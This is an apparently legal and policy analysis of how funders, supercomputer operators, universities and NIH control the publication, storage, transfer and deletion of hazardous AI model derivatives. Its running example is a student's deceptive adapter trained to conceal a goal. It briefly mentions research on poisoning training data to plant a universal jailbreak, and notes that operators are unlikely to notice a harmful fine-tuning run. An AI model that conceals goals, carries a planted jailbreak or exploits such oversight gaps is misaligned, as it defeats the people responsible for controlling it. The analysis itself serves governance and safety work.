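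ARIA doesn't require approval for publication, but the university must notify it before anybody publishes any results, at least 30 days ahead where practicable and never less than 48 hours. This leaves time for a patent application. ARIA could also use the notice period to raise a safety concern, though it has no right under this clause to stop the publication.

Another ARIA clause requires recipients whose work could interact with the public to consider risks to the public's physical safety and security and to take suitable precautions. Releasing a dangerous model is arguably such an interaction, but the wording fits a field trial better.

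UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder in the UK, often supports universities through intermediaries that add their own terms. One is RAi UK, a responsible-AI program. Under its *Collaboration Terms and Conditions* (2025), a recipient with outside partners must sign a written agreement with them before the project starts. In it, they must settle who owns the intellectual property, how each may use it and how they will publish. They could easily add a paragraph on who may hold the model weights, although RAi UK doesn't require one. RAi UK's own contract ends on the project's end date.

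### US federal grants

Most US federal research grants follow the Uniform Guidance, government-wide rules in Title 2, Part 200 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2 CFR 200). The version that took effect in October 2024 requires recipients to take reasonable cybersecurity measures to safeguard information, including information that the agency has designated as sensitive or that the recipient considers sensitive.

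This rule probably covers a hazardous derivative if somebody has identified it as sensitive. A university that assesses an adapter and labels it dangerous has a clearer duty to protect it than one that never assesses it. The rule would work better if the agency named the weights in the award.

NSF expects researchers to publish promptly and to give other researchers access, within a reasonable time, to the data and supporting materials they created under the award. An adapter that other groups need in order to check a paper could well count as supporting material. NSF can make exceptions, so a team that plans to withhold a model should explain this in its proposal's data management plan.

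Recipients can generally own what they create, but the government keeps the right to use copyrighted works from the project for federal purposes and to let others do so. It has a similar right over the data, which matters for models because it applies whether or not copyright protects weights, a question that remains unsettled. An award may also leave ownership to a further contract, as in the US Department of Energy's template for AI research awards, *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*.

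After a project ends and the agency closes out the award, the agency can still audit the spending and recover money that the university shouldn't have charged to the grant. The university must usually keep its records for three years after submitting its final financial report. The Guidance doesn't list the duty to safeguard information among the responsibilities that continue after closeout.

| Terms | Control over publication | Storage or security | What explicitly continues after the award |
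|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, Alignment Project | No general approval rule | No standard for models | Audits and financial records for seven years, and branding rules |
| UK model *Grant Funding Agreement* | Optional approval of publicity | Optional duty to report and respond to incidents | Audits and records for a period the department chooses |
| ARIA | Advance notice, but no veto | Secure storage of all results | Audits for seven years, notice before publication and other listed duties, but not storage |
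| US Uniform Guidance | No general approval rule | Reasonable measures to protect sensitive information | Audits, recovery of improper costs, and records, usually for three years |

### Why a US university may refuse a publication restriction

A cautious funder might want the right to approve the release of a hazardous model. US universities have a legal reason to resist, because they can lose an exemption from export controls if they accept that condition.

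Export controls restrict the transfer of certain technology to other countries. They also apply inside the United States, where showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country. Without an exemption, a university might need a government license before a foreign doctoral student could work with a controlled file in its laboratory.

The fundamental research exclusion spares universities most of this work. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations don't control technology or software that results from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

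The regulations treat results as intended for publication to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them. A sponsor may briefly review a paper to protect its confidential information or to file for a patent. But if the university gives the sponsor a veto over publication, the affected results lose the exclusion until the restriction ends. The university must then determine whether the export rules control those results, for which countries, and whether anyone on the team needs a license.

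Losing the exclusion doesn't automatically make a model a controlled item. An adapter that teaches a public chatbot to conceal a goal probably wouldn't need a license for most destinations. It could be harder to determine whether a model trained to write intrusion software needs one. Universities tend to protect the exclusion in either case because it saves them from analyzing every project.

ARIA's notice period seems compatible with the exclusion because ARIA can't block publication. The optional approval clause in the UK's model agreement is riskier. It covers announcements, comments and publicity material about the project, and lets the department refuse permission or require edits. If a department applied it to research results, a US university would have good reason to object. This could come up, since AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* names researchers at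 Yale, MIT and Stanford among the Alignment Project's award recipients. DSIT's agreement separately requires recipients to obey the export-control laws of the countries where they operate.

The applicant's own plan can cause the same problem less visibly. If a team says in its proposal that it will share a dangerous adapter only with vetted groups, the researchers can still change their minds and publish, but once the agreement incorporates the proposal, they may have accepted a restriction. The university could argue that the restriction exists for general safety and not for national security, but that distinction is hard to draw for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

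A funder could avoid most of this difficulty by requiring the university to do its own safety review before release and leaving the decision to the university. It could also set a storage standard, which controls who can access the file without forbidding publication. But the funder then couldn't stop a release it considers reckless.

### Withheld payments, termination and debarment

A funder's easiest remedy is to stop paying. AISI normally pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on its milestones, and AISI's *Grants* describes the same arrangement for its smaller Challenge Fund. ARIA pays monthly or quarterly in arrears. By the time a university sends a claim, it has already spent the money on salaries and other costs, so the funder can put pressure on it by withholding payment, without having to sue.

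Under DSIT's agreement, the department can respond to a default by suspending payments, reducing or ending the grant, or demanding repayment of all or part of it within 30 days. If the department thinks the recipient can fix the problem, it must first give them a reasonable opportunity to do so.

ARIA has less power to recover money. It can demand full repayment if it ends the agreement over bribery, fraud or an unlawful subsidy. A university that left a dangerous model on an open server could lose the rest of its ARIA grant, but it would probably keep the money it had already received.

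Both funders can also end an agreement when the recipient is not at fault, DSIT with 30 working days' notice and ARIA with 60 days' notice. This lets a funder leave a project that has become too risky even if no clause covers the risk, but ending the agreement doesn't oblige the researchers to delete anything.

In some cases, control over money may be a funder's only way to enforce its terms. The UK's model grant agreement lets departments state either that the parties intend to make a contract or that they don't. A department that chooses the second statement could still withhold a payment, but it would have trouble suing a university for breach of contract over a leaked model.

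US agencies have similar remedies under the Uniform Guidance. They can withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs, suspend or terminate the award, and deny further funding for the project. They can also begin proceedings for debarment, which excludes a person or institution from awards across the federal government, usually for up to three years. Agencies mostly reserve debarment for fraud and serious misconduct, so a university is unlikely to be debarred for storing one adapter poorly.

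The Guidance also allows an agency to terminate an award that no longer serves program goals or agency priorities, to the extent the law permits. Agencies used such powers quickly in 2025. NSF began terminating grants on April 18 and had ended more than 1,000 within about a month. At the end of July it suspended roughly 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles.

Courts have set some limits on grant terminations and suspensions. In June 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ordered agencies to restore University of California grants they had ended by form letter without a specific explanation. In August she ruled that suspending grants to the university's Los Angeles campus violated that order. Nine days later, the Supreme Court made such orders harder to obtain. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, it held five to four that challenges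 to grant terminations probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money and generally can't order an agency to reinstate a grant. In September another judge found that the government had cut Harvard's funding in unlawful retaliation for protected speech.

An agency can cut off a project's funding within days, while the university may spend months trying to get the money back. But ending a grant doesn't give the agency control of the researchers' files. It may even leave a hazardous model less carefully managed, if the university loses the staff who were looking after it.

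### A student who leaves with the weights

Suppose the student finishes the project and the award ends. Six months later, the student takes a job elsewhere with the adapter on a personal laptop, then posts the adapter online.

If DSIT had funded the work through the Alignment Project, the student would probably not be a party to the agreement. AISI requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organization, which excludes most doctoral students. The funder makes its agreement with the university, which is responsible for its collaborators. AISI also told applicants that the agreement would end if the applicant moved to another university during the project, which determines what happens to the money but not to any copy of the model that the applicant takes along.

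The standard terms wouldn't have forbidden the upload even during the project, so DSIT would have little basis for complaint. But if the university had promised in its application to share the adapter only with vetted groups, DSIT could argue that the parties meant this promise to continue after the funding period, since a promise of limited access would achieve little if it expired with the grant. The university would reply that the agreement had ended and contained no rule about sharing the adapter afterwards. DSIT would also have no payment left to withhold.

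ARIA's agreement is more useful here because the duty to give notice before publication survives the award and applies to publication "by any person". The university could therefore be in breach because a former student posted the adapter without telling anyone. Whether the student has any duty depends partly on who owns the work. If a university lets researchers own what they create, as some do, ARIA requires it to impose the intellectual property terms on them, including the notice duty. A student who owns the adapter should therefore have accepted that duty, but a student whose university owns it may not have accepted any duty. ARIA does not require the university to pass on the storage duty in either case.

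ARIA also asks to be told when a principal investigator or a named key researcher leaves. The university then has 60 days to propose a successor or agree to transfer the grant. The notice could prompt someone to ask what the researcher is taking, but the clause is about who will continue the research, and it doesn't cover a student the contract never named.

Under a US federal grant, the agency could examine how the university spent the money and whether it protected sensitive information during the award. The agency would have no obvious claim against the student, but the university might have one under its own rules on property and data, if the student had agreed to them.

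The philanthropic fund in the test case can write better terms because it isn't tied to a government template. It could require everyone with access to the adapter to sign an undertaking before training begins, covering storage, copying and what happens when they leave. It could hold back the last payment until the university had listed every remaining copy and named the person responsible for each. The grant agreement could also state that these duties continue after the award ends, and for how long.

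Such terms would give the university a direct promise from the student, which it could enforce after the student had left. The fund would still have a contract only with the university, unless the promise also named the fund. If the university decided that suing a former student over a file wasn't worth the trouble, the fund's only remaining option might be to refuse the university's next application.

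## Conditions on public supercomputers and university clusters

The philanthropic fund in the test case may want the deceptive adapter to stay among a few vetted groups, while the supercomputer's operator probably expects the team to publish. Public computing programs in the US and the UK give away computing time partly so that other people can use the results. Unlike Meta and the fund, operators can stop a training job partway through. But their storage rules mostly protect other people's confidential data and free up disk space, and a researcher who follows them ends up copying the model to another machine.

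### What five programs allot time for

Besides ACCESS, US researchers can apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF-led program that offers computing time, datasets and models from government agencies and companies. It began as a pilot in 2024 and has supported more than 600 research projects, according to NSF. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run its new operations center, as Jamison reported in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (2026).

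Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is the UK's most powerful public computing facility. It belongs to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national network of AI supercomputers. The network's Cambridge machine used to be Dawn. Since October 15, 2026, UKRI's entry-level call, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, has offered a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith. Empire AI serves a consortium of research institutions in New York State. EuroHPC JU, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, gives free computing time at what it calls AI Factories, through separate calls for industry and science.

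| Program | Permitted purpose | What users must publish or report |
|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | The approved project, in any field, if the research is open | Users must be prepared to publish, and they file progress and final reports |
| NAIRR | Research or teaching with an AI component, usually finished within 12 months | Results must be open, and products public "to the extent possible" |
| Isambard-AI | The project described to the operator, with no commercial use | Results must be freely available |
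| Empire AI | The approved project, by members of the consortium | An acknowledgment, a brief report and one slide |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | The purpose of the particular call | An acknowledgment, a report and help with dissemination events |

Several of these programs openly welcome work like the student's. NAIRR's focus areas include AI interpretability, security and trust. UKRI's funding terms for Isambard-AI, reproduced in University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, list AI safety research first among the machine's purposes. A presentation from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which runs Isambard, lists a project on how easily an attacker could poison a model's training data to plant a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the model past its safeguards. Studying this presumably requires training models with the jailbreak in them.

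### What reviewers ask before training starts

Reviewers of applications for computing time could ask how the finished model might be misused, but US reviewers mostly consider other things. ACCESS reviewers judge the methods, the research plan, whether the project will use the machine efficiently, and whether the request is consistent with any supporting grant. If the team already has a grant that passed scientific review, ACCESS reviewers don't review the science again. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists NAIRR's criteria, which cover fit with the focus areas, readiness, feasibility, need, experience and the estimate of resources.

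UK reviewers sometimes ask more of applicants. In the *AI open access call* (2026), which offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million processor hours on Isambard-AI, reviewers scored applicants on how they would manage ethical issues and responsible research. The reviewers were other applicants, who each received up to five proposals. For awards of up to 10,000 hours, program staff do a lighter review of novelty, expected outputs and fit with government priorities.

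The smallest requests therefore get the lightest review, which makes sense for rationing scarce computing time but less sense for controlling hazards. An adapter takes little computing time to train, so the student would probably apply through one of the easier routes. At ACCESS, the smallest projects require only an abstract, and a graduate student can lead one with an advisor's involvement.

ACCESS also publishes the title and abstract of every approved project, along with the lead researcher's name and institution. Empire AI publishes much the same information. If a student candidly describes a dangerous model in the abstract, the public can learn that the model will soon exist and who will have it.

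### Forbidden uses and borrowed license terms

Training a model to deny having a goal doesn't break the ordinary rules of public supercomputers and university clusters. ACCESS forbids users from using its resources for financial gain or anything unlawful, and from trying to get around security controls. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* prohibit more, including spam, malicious software, impersonation, fraud, terrorism and abusive behavior. Like Meta's policy on deception, these rules cover things a user does to other people. The University of Birmingham, which runs a national machine called Baskerville, bans introducing malware or testing security without permission. A student testing a model trained for cyberattacks would therefore need to be careful about where it ran.

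It is harder to tell how acceptable-use rules apply to offensive models. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits creating or storing obscene or defamatory material, which a model like GPT-4chan could generate in large amounts. Researchers with a genuine academic need for such material must get written permission in advance from the University of Bristol's chief digital and information officer.

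The same policy has a stricter procedure for material meant to radicalize people. Researchers who intend to access, store or distribute it for legitimate work must first get written permission from a research ethics committee. They must then notify the university's information security staff, the director of the supercomputing center and the university secretary's office.

Bristol could adapt this procedure for hazardous derivatives. It covers storage and distribution, and someone other than the researcher decides before the work starts. Defining which models need permission would be difficult, because a definition broad enough to catch every deceptive model would also send many harmless ones to the committee. UKRI's terms for Isambard-AI require ethical approval before some work begins, but that clause concerns the project to build and run the supercomputer, which UKRI defines to exclude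 users' own research.

Some operators also make violating a license a breach of their own rules. Bristol's policy forbids breaking software licensing agreements, and ACCESS requires users to follow the terms of third-party applications. NSF describes Meta's contribution to NAIRR as support for research on Llama "consistent with applicable model licenses", so researchers with an allocation must still follow Meta's conditions.

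A supercomputing center's policy on software licenses could make a weak model license easier to enforce. Suppose a student at Bristol trains Llama 3.3 to stop refusing dangerous requests, which seems to break Meta's rule on safety measures. The center could suspend the student for breaking its policy, without proving that anyone owns a copyright in the weights. But it would have to learn about the job, and the policy would apply only if model weights count as software, which is arguable.

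Borrowing other people's terms can also create contradictions. Bristol makes users guarantee that the conditions on any software they install don't conflict with its own terms. If weights count as software and Bristol's rule on free results covers derivatives, nobody could honestly give that guarantee for a model under AI2's high-risk license, which forbids releasing derivatives.

### How much of the work has to be public

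Proprietary or confidential work isn't eligible for ACCESS, but academic teams don't have to release every file. ACCESS accepts publication or "other appropriate forms of scholarly dissemination", so a paper describing the deceptive adapter and the test results would seem to meet this standard, even if the adapter stayed private.

ACCESS puts some pressure on teams to publish by releasing credits in stages. Teams on the three smaller tiers receive half of their credits at first. To get the rest, they must file a progress report that identifies any publications they are working on.

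NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* required all project results to be "open and publishable". Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a guide for its own researchers, adds that teams should make all project products public "to the extent possible". On any natural reading, those products include adapters. In their January 2026 slides, Dahan and colleagues told applicants, without that qualification, that research products "must be made openly available".

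Slides tend to shorten rules, so the qualified version is probably a better guide to what NAIRR would require, but it is still vague. "Possible" might mean only that nothing technical or legal prevents release, in which case releasing a dangerous adapter is as possible as releasing a safe one. It might also take account of what a responsible researcher would do. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to declare restrictions on access, including any "proprietary datasets or outputs", so the program seems to expect that some outputs will be restricted. It would be odd if NAIRR allowed restrictions to protect trade secrets but did not allow a model to be withheld for safety.

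Bristol's wording is the firmest. Isambard users must comply with subsidy law, and all results "must be freely made available for wider societal benefit". A student could easily take the requirement about results as an instruction to post a model's weights.

The sentence could reasonably be read less strictly. Bristol put it under a heading on subsidy control and commercial use, and subsidy law is meant to stop public money from giving particular businesses an unfair advantage. "Freely" could therefore mean without charge, without requiring a team to share with everyone who asks. A team that shared an adapter at no cost with any qualified group would not be giving a business an advantage.

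The sentence also refers to UKRI's terms, which are softer. They require "every reasonable effort" to ensure that users disseminate "useful results" to the public and to others who can benefit, and that nobody does the research for private or commercial gain. The useful result of the student's project is arguably its finding about which detection methods work. Other groups would reply that the adapter is the most useful result, because they can't check the finding without it.

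UKRI doesn't seem to require all results produced on the machine to be free. A separate UKRI route gives small and medium-sized businesses 20,000 processor hours on Isambard-AI and Zenith to develop AI products before they go on sale. A company would probably have little reason to do that if it had to give the product away. Those companies' offer letters may contain different terms, but the arrangement makes it less plausible that Bristol would force a university to publish a hazardous file.

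EuroHPC's general commitments for users don't include releasing models, although individual calls can add conditions. Empire AI doesn't require release, and it treats data on its systems as the property of the principal investigator and the project, subject to university and funder policies.

### Storage rules for other people's secrets

Operators do have rules about sensitive data. Empire AI accepts only non-confidential data, because its systems don't yet meet federal security requirements for controlled government information or support protected medical records. The University of Birmingham's *Acceptable Use Policy and Conditions of Use* lets researchers process confidential, personal or export-controlled data on Baskerville only with suitable security and approvals. Isambard accepts data up to OFFICIAL, the lowest tier in the UK government's classification scheme. This includes the more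 sensitive material within that tier, but users have to apply the extra controls themselves.

These rules suit data that someone already has a right or a duty to keep private, such as a hospital's patient records or a company's unpublished designs. The operator doesn't want such data to leak from its machine. The student's adapter poses a different problem, because the hazard is what it does when someone runs it. It contains nobody's secrets, since the student trained it on invented documents and a public model.

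NAIRR Secure, the part of the program that the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead, has the same emphasis. It supports research on data that only approved people may use, carried out in secure environments. An environment built to stop patient records from leaving could probably also contain a dangerous model, and its operators could extend it to that purpose. For now, it is unclear whether a student with a hazardous adapter but no sensitive data would qualify for access.

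Isambard nevertheless gives the adapter better protection than many departments would. Each project has its own storage area that only its members can open, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Project Policies*. Bristol also makes users responsible for securing their material "appropriately" but doesn't define the word, so a lawyer could dispute its meaning, as with ARIA's duty to store results securely.

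### Deletion and the copies it produces

That protection ends with the project. According to *Storage spaces*, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing then deletes whatever remains in the shared project storage and in members' own directories. It keeps no backup and tells users to copy anything they want to keep before the end date. Its advice on follow-on work says it normally expects all data to have been moved off the machine by then.

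Other operators delete files on different schedules:

| Machine | When the operator deletes a user's files |
|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | After the project's end date |
| Empire AI | About three months after the allocation runs out, or at any time after misuse |
| GWDG cluster, Göttingen | After a project or account expires and a grace period has passed |
| Appalachian State University cluster | After 60 days without a change to the file |
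| IREI, a research computing service in Iceland | Six months after the project ends |

The reason is usually space. GWDG's *Data Retention Policy* cites limited capacity and the need to replace old storage systems. Appalachian State University's *Storage* (2026) says the cluster has 18 terabytes for all its users and tells them to keep a copy elsewhere. Roughly 130 merged 70-billion-weight models would fill that system, but deleting one adapter would free very little space. On Empire AI, an adapter would fit in the free 100-gigabyte home directory and could stay there for about two months after the operator had asked the student to remove a merged model.

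Automatic deletion can leave a hazardous derivative less secure. The operator removes the copy from a professionally run machine that only project members can use, but a student who wants to keep the work will already have copied the adapter elsewhere, perhaps to the university's cluster or a laptop. This can happen even if the student obeys every storage rule.

Empire AI's right to delete files after misuse is more useful. Empire AI can remove data without notice if it detects misuse, or if a funding agency, a law enforcement agency or an appropriate official at the user's university directs it to. A university that discovered a student's dangerous model on Empire AI could have it deleted without the student's cooperation. A government funder could do the same, though it's unclear whether a philanthropic fund counts as a "funding agency". Deletion would remove only the copy on Empire AI's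 disks.

Closing an account doesn't always destroy its contents. Under IREI's *Resource Policies*, when an account is closed abruptly, the operator either deletes the data or transfers it to the principal investigator. If a student in Iceland lost access for mishandling a hazardous model, the professor might receive the model. That could be a good outcome, since the professor is easier to find and has more to lose, but the transfer rule doesn't require the professor to store the model any better.

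### Rules that follow a copy off the machine

Once the adapter is on a laptop, the operator can control it only if the user has made a promise that still applies there. Bristol's terms come closest to including such a promise.

Before giving access, Bristol may carry out a due-diligence assessment of the institution or the project. Users may then exchange data only with locations that the assessment lists and that Bristol or UKRI has approved. A student who copied the adapter to an unlisted server would be in breach. But the rule covers only transfers to and from the supercomputer, so if the student copied the adapter to an approved university server and from there to a laptop, the second transfer would not be covered.

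Bristol also makes the user's institution wholly responsible for complying with export-control and national-security law in relation to "any output" of the project. A model copied to another machine is still an output, so the duty still applies to it. The duty adds little because the law applies anyway, but it would give Bristol its own contract claim against an institution that unlawfully exported a controlled model.

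The institution must also cover Bristol against third-party claims over the institution's use of the machine. If somebody stole the adapter from a laptop and used it to cause harm, and the victim sued Bristol for supplying the computing power, the student's university could have to pay. The university therefore has a financial reason to protect the copy, much as it does under Meta's indemnity, although Bristol doesn't tell it how.

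The strongest commitment that still applies after work leaves Isambard is to make the results available. A university might therefore have to explain to Bristol why it kept an adapter private, but it ordinarily wouldn't have to justify posting one.

The University of Bologna's data rules for a precision-medicine computing service are more restrictive. Users may share data only with authorized members of an approved project, and they must avoid unauthorized copying or redistribution. If "data" included trained models, the rules would limit their release to others. But the rules were clearly written for medical information, and a researcher could reasonably say that an adapter trained on invented text is not that kind of data.

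### Classifying files by secrecy, age or origin

The student will probably move the adapter to the university's own cluster, where the university can set any rules it likes. How much the university gains from this control depends on whether its data rules cover hazardous models.

Birmingham's categories (sensitive, confidential, personal, export-controlled and "otherwise regulated") don't clearly cover a model trained on public text to attack computer networks. Such a model isn't personal or confidential, and export controls may or may not apply to it. That leaves "sensitive", which Birmingham doesn't define. A research group could voluntarily classify its model as sensitive, and the extra controls would then apply, but a group that didn't consider the question would probably treat the model as ordinary research output.

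A university could solve this by adding a category for models, based on what they can do and how much harm a leak would cause. An IT department can't work out the hazard from the file, because an adapter trained to produce insults looks the same on a disk as one trained to write recipes. The person who trains a model organism usually knows its bad property best, so a short declaration at the time of training would supply most of the information needed to classify it.

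Clusters often use age to decide which files to delete, perhaps because it is the easiest property for a computer to check. Appalachian State's 60-day rule deletes an adapter that has not been modified in that time, whether or not it is dangerous. A student could keep a dangerous adapter by continuing to modify it.

A university could also screen models by origin, keeping those from developers in certain countries off its cluster. ACCESS already excludes users associated with organizations on several US government lists. An origin rule would be simple to apply to a file downloaded straight from Alibaba, but harder to apply to derivatives. The Tübingen team, for example, made its model organism in Germany from Qwen, a Chinese base model. A rule based on who made the file would allow the organism, while one based on the base model would ban it along with every other Qwen derivative. Enforcing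 the second version would require someone to trace each file's ancestry through model cards that are often incomplete.

A Llama model trained on documents that Qwen wrote would be even harder to classify, because its original weights would be American but its training text would come from a Chinese model. The university would need its own definition of a derivative. Even a well-drafted origin rule would not assess what a model does, so the student's deceptive Llama adapter would pass, while a harmless translation model built on Qwen might not.

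### Who accepts the terms

Each ACCESS user accepts the policy personally, whereas a person who clicks to accept the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's terms makes a contract on behalf of their institution and guarantees that they have authority to do so. The centre's *Access Terms and Policies* say that it records the date of each acceptance as evidence in case of a dispute, and that users must accept again whenever the terms change.

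A doctoral student who clicks through this page probably doesn't have that authority. In a dispute, the university might deny that it had agreed to anything, and Bristol might hold the student responsible for claiming to have it. In practice, the university will often be bound in another way. UKRI sends the project lead a formal offer letter with award terms, and logging in and using the machine then counts as accepting UKRI's terms. In the 2026 open access call, the lead of an academic project had to be a lecturer or above.

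Bristol also lets account holders create sub-accounts only for employees of institutions or other legal entities named on the UKRI award. This works in countries where doctoral students are employees, but many in the UK live on scholarships, so the wording would exclude quite a few of the people who train models. Bristol presumably doesn't mean it so strictly.

### Suspension, halted jobs and reports to others

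Bristol can suspend a user's access if it or UKRI thinks the user is breaking the terms, and then discuss it with the project's leader. It can also stop a running program, or slow or stop a data transfer, if that is necessary to protect the machine, other users' work or its own "legitimate interests". It can close accounts for a serious breach, or if use of the machine poses a security risk to "any third party".

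Of the powers these programs hold, the third-party ground comes closest to one based on hazard. A model trained to attack hospital networks might well pose a risk to third parties, and Bristol could then close the project's accounts even if the training had broken no specific rule. Closing them would contain the model only if Bristol acted before the student copied the weights off the machine.

But an operator can use these powers only if it knows what a job is for. Birmingham reserves the right to monitor, inspect and record activity on Baskerville where the law allows it, and Bristol can ask users for information about their material to check that they are complying. Staff who monitor a supercomputer usually look for stolen passwords, cryptocurrency mining and jobs that disrupt other people's work. A fine-tuning run with a harmful purpose uses the same software and about as much power as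 a legitimate one, so staff are unlikely to notice it without a tip.

Operators can also report users to people and institutions with more influence over them. The Bristol center may tell the principal investigator and the agency that awarded the computing time about even a minor breach. Birmingham may inform the user's university and funders and recover the cost of investigating. Empire AI can notify the project's leader, the university or the government.

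For a hazardous derivative, the operator's reports to the student's university and the fund may do more good than a suspension. The university can discipline the student and secure the copy on its own cluster, and the fund can withhold a payment. Neither can see what the student does on an outside supercomputer, so they may first learn of a problem from the operator's report.

The UK government described a similar set of responses in April 2026, after a member of the House of Lords asked how it prevented people from using AIRR machines to infringe copyright. In the answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that breaches could lead to an investigation by the host institution, suspended or terminated access, withdrawn computing time and contractual remedies. She gave no example of a breach, though the question hadn't asked for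 one. The exchange was about training data and didn't cover what should happen if someone used the machines to train a dangerous model.

ACCESS has closed accounts, but for reasons unrelated to models. Following a July 2025 NSF notice on research security, it began terminating the accounts of users associated with organizations on the restricted lists. It also stopped processing requests from projects that include anyone without an eligible institution or with an email address that doesn't match the institution they name, so one collaborator with a Gmail address can now prevent a team from extending its allocation.

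This shows that a computing program can enforce a rule quickly when the test is simple, such as checking a name or email domain against a list. Deciding whether an adapter is too dangerous to keep would take judgment and some knowledge of the field, and ACCESS has not told its reviewers to look for hazards or storage plans.

### When the grant limits access and the allocation expects release

Suppose the student's university promised the fund, in a binding grant agreement, to share the adapter only with vetted groups. The same team then needs time on a supercomputer.

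On ACCESS, the two commitments can probably coexist. The research is open because the student publishes the method and results in a paper, even though only groups that apply and qualify get the adapter. ACCESS also tells users to follow confidentiality agreements, so it evidently doesn't think every such agreement makes a project ineligible. If the fund had demanded a veto over the paper, however, ACCESS could fairly call the work confidential and refuse it.

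NAIRR is more likely to produce a direct contradiction, because its applicants must include a plan for public dissemination. A student who wants a good review might promise to post every model the project creates, when someone else in the group may already have told the fund the opposite. Each set of reviewers would see a reasonable plan, and only the university could notice that it couldn't carry out both.

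A team that plans to withhold an adapter's weights can avoid a dispute with NAIRR by stating the limit and the reason for it in the proposal, along with what it will release instead. It could release the code, the test results and a harmless version of the adapter. NAIRR could then reject the proposal before any training began. If it awarded computing time on those terms, it would find it hard to object later that the weights weren't public.

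On Isambard-AI, the university would argue that the reasonable effort UKRI asks for doesn't include breaking a contract with a funder. Bristol might answer that the university had caused the problem by agreeing to both sets of terms. That reply would be fair if the university hadn't disclosed the grant, but much weaker if the project description had mentioned the limited access, because Bristol gives access for the project as the applicant described it.

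Empire AI would not object to a student keeping an adapter private, but it might object to storing the adapter on its system, which accepts only non-confidential data. If the grant agreement describes the weights as confidential, the student arguably can't keep them there. The fund could avoid this problem by stating who may receive the adapter without calling it confidential, though it might then question whether the weights should be on a system unsuited to confidential data.

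EuroHPC's conditions would be the simplest to meet. The student could give a talk at one of its events, file the report and acknowledge the machine without handing over the adapter.

The situation is harder when nobody compares the documents until the paper is ready. The student wants to upload the adapter and cites the supercomputer's rule on openness, while the fund cites the grant. The fund has the stronger position because it received a promise about this particular file, whereas the operator's rule covers results in general.

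The university should keep the adapter private for now, publish the paper, and ask the operator to agree in writing that this is enough. If the operator refuses, the university can ask the fund to relax its limit and post the adapter if the fund agrees. If the university uploaded the adapter first, it would have no comparable way to resolve the problem with the fund, because other people would already have copies.

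## Biomedical rules that follow a model into storage and transfer

Researchers who train a generative AI model on certain US government collections of human genetic data may not keep the model after their project ends. Until then, they may share it only with collaborators whom the government has also approved. Strict conditions on storing and releasing a trained model are therefore possible, even when the base model is free. But most of the biomedical examples protect patients' privacy or a supplier's interests, and they work because someone controls something researchers need and can't easily get elsewhere. The US policy on dangerous biology, which is based on the hazard, applies mainly to laboratory work.

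### Models trained on NIH genomic data

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, controls access to large collections of people's genetic and health information. Researchers must apply to use them. Those NIH accepts, called Approved Users, work under the Data Use Certification Agreement, which bars them from giving the data or any "Data Derivative" to anyone not named in their application without NIH's written approval.

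NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) applied this contract to AI. NIH now counts generative models that Approved Users develop with the controlled data, and the models' weights, as Data Derivatives. Until NIH issues further guidance, Approved Users may continue to train such models if NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also Approved Users, and they may not retain it when the project closes. A team that wants to keep using its model can ask to renew the project.

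None of the Llama, Gemma or ImpACT licenses is this strict. Google's terms for older Gemma models require researchers to delete derivatives only after Google ends their rights, whereas NIH's rule also applies to researchers who have complied with every requirement.

NIH is concerned that a model might reveal its training data, so that anyone who received the weights could extract information about the participants. The Munich court reasoned similarly about song lyrics, but it had seen the model output the lyrics. NIH's rule requires no such evidence and covers even a model that has memorized nothing.

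The notice is awkwardly worded on whether users may train generative models. NIH warns that training one on the data may risk disclosure and so violate the agreement, but then allows Approved Users to continue training. Presumably the difference is whether NIH has approved the particular use.

Suppose a colleague of the student in the test case fine-tunes Llama 3.3 on controlled NIH data to answer questions about genetic variants. Meta's license would let the colleague publish the adapter, but NIH's agreement would forbid this and require the colleague to give up the adapter at the end of the project. NIH's conditions come with the training data, so they would apply even though Llama is free to download and the adapter contains none of Meta's weights.

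The same rule doesn't depend on what a model can do. A model trained on public text to attack hospital networks could cause much more harm than the colleague's adapter, but the notice wouldn't apply to it because it would contain no NIH data.

### NIH's security standard and the consequences of a breach

Since January 25, 2025, NIH has also required researchers to follow NIST SP 800-171 when they access, handle or store the controlled data, according to University of Delaware's *Important Update to NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025). This is a federal standard for protecting sensitive government information on other organizations' computers. Its controls are specific enough to check one by one, which makes it much more definite than ARIA's duty to store results "securely".

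According to COGR, an association of US research institutions, the person who applies for the data has to attest that the institution's computer systems meet the standard. COGR says the requirements are much stricter than NIH's previous guidance. Few geneticists could judge whether the systems comply, so the attestation is only as reliable as what the university's IT staff tell them.

NIH's notice on AI doesn't expressly require researchers to keep a trained model on a system that meets the standard. But NIH treats the model as a derivative of the data and worries that it could disclose them, so a university would take a risk by moving the weights to an ordinary departmental server.

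The notice sets no penalty of its own, but someone who shares a model improperly breaks the Data Use Certification Agreement. NIH decides whose applications to approve and renew, which gives it considerable influence over a research group that expects to need the data for years. If NIH also funds the project, it can use the ordinary grant remedies. None of these measures would retrieve a copy that had already leaked.

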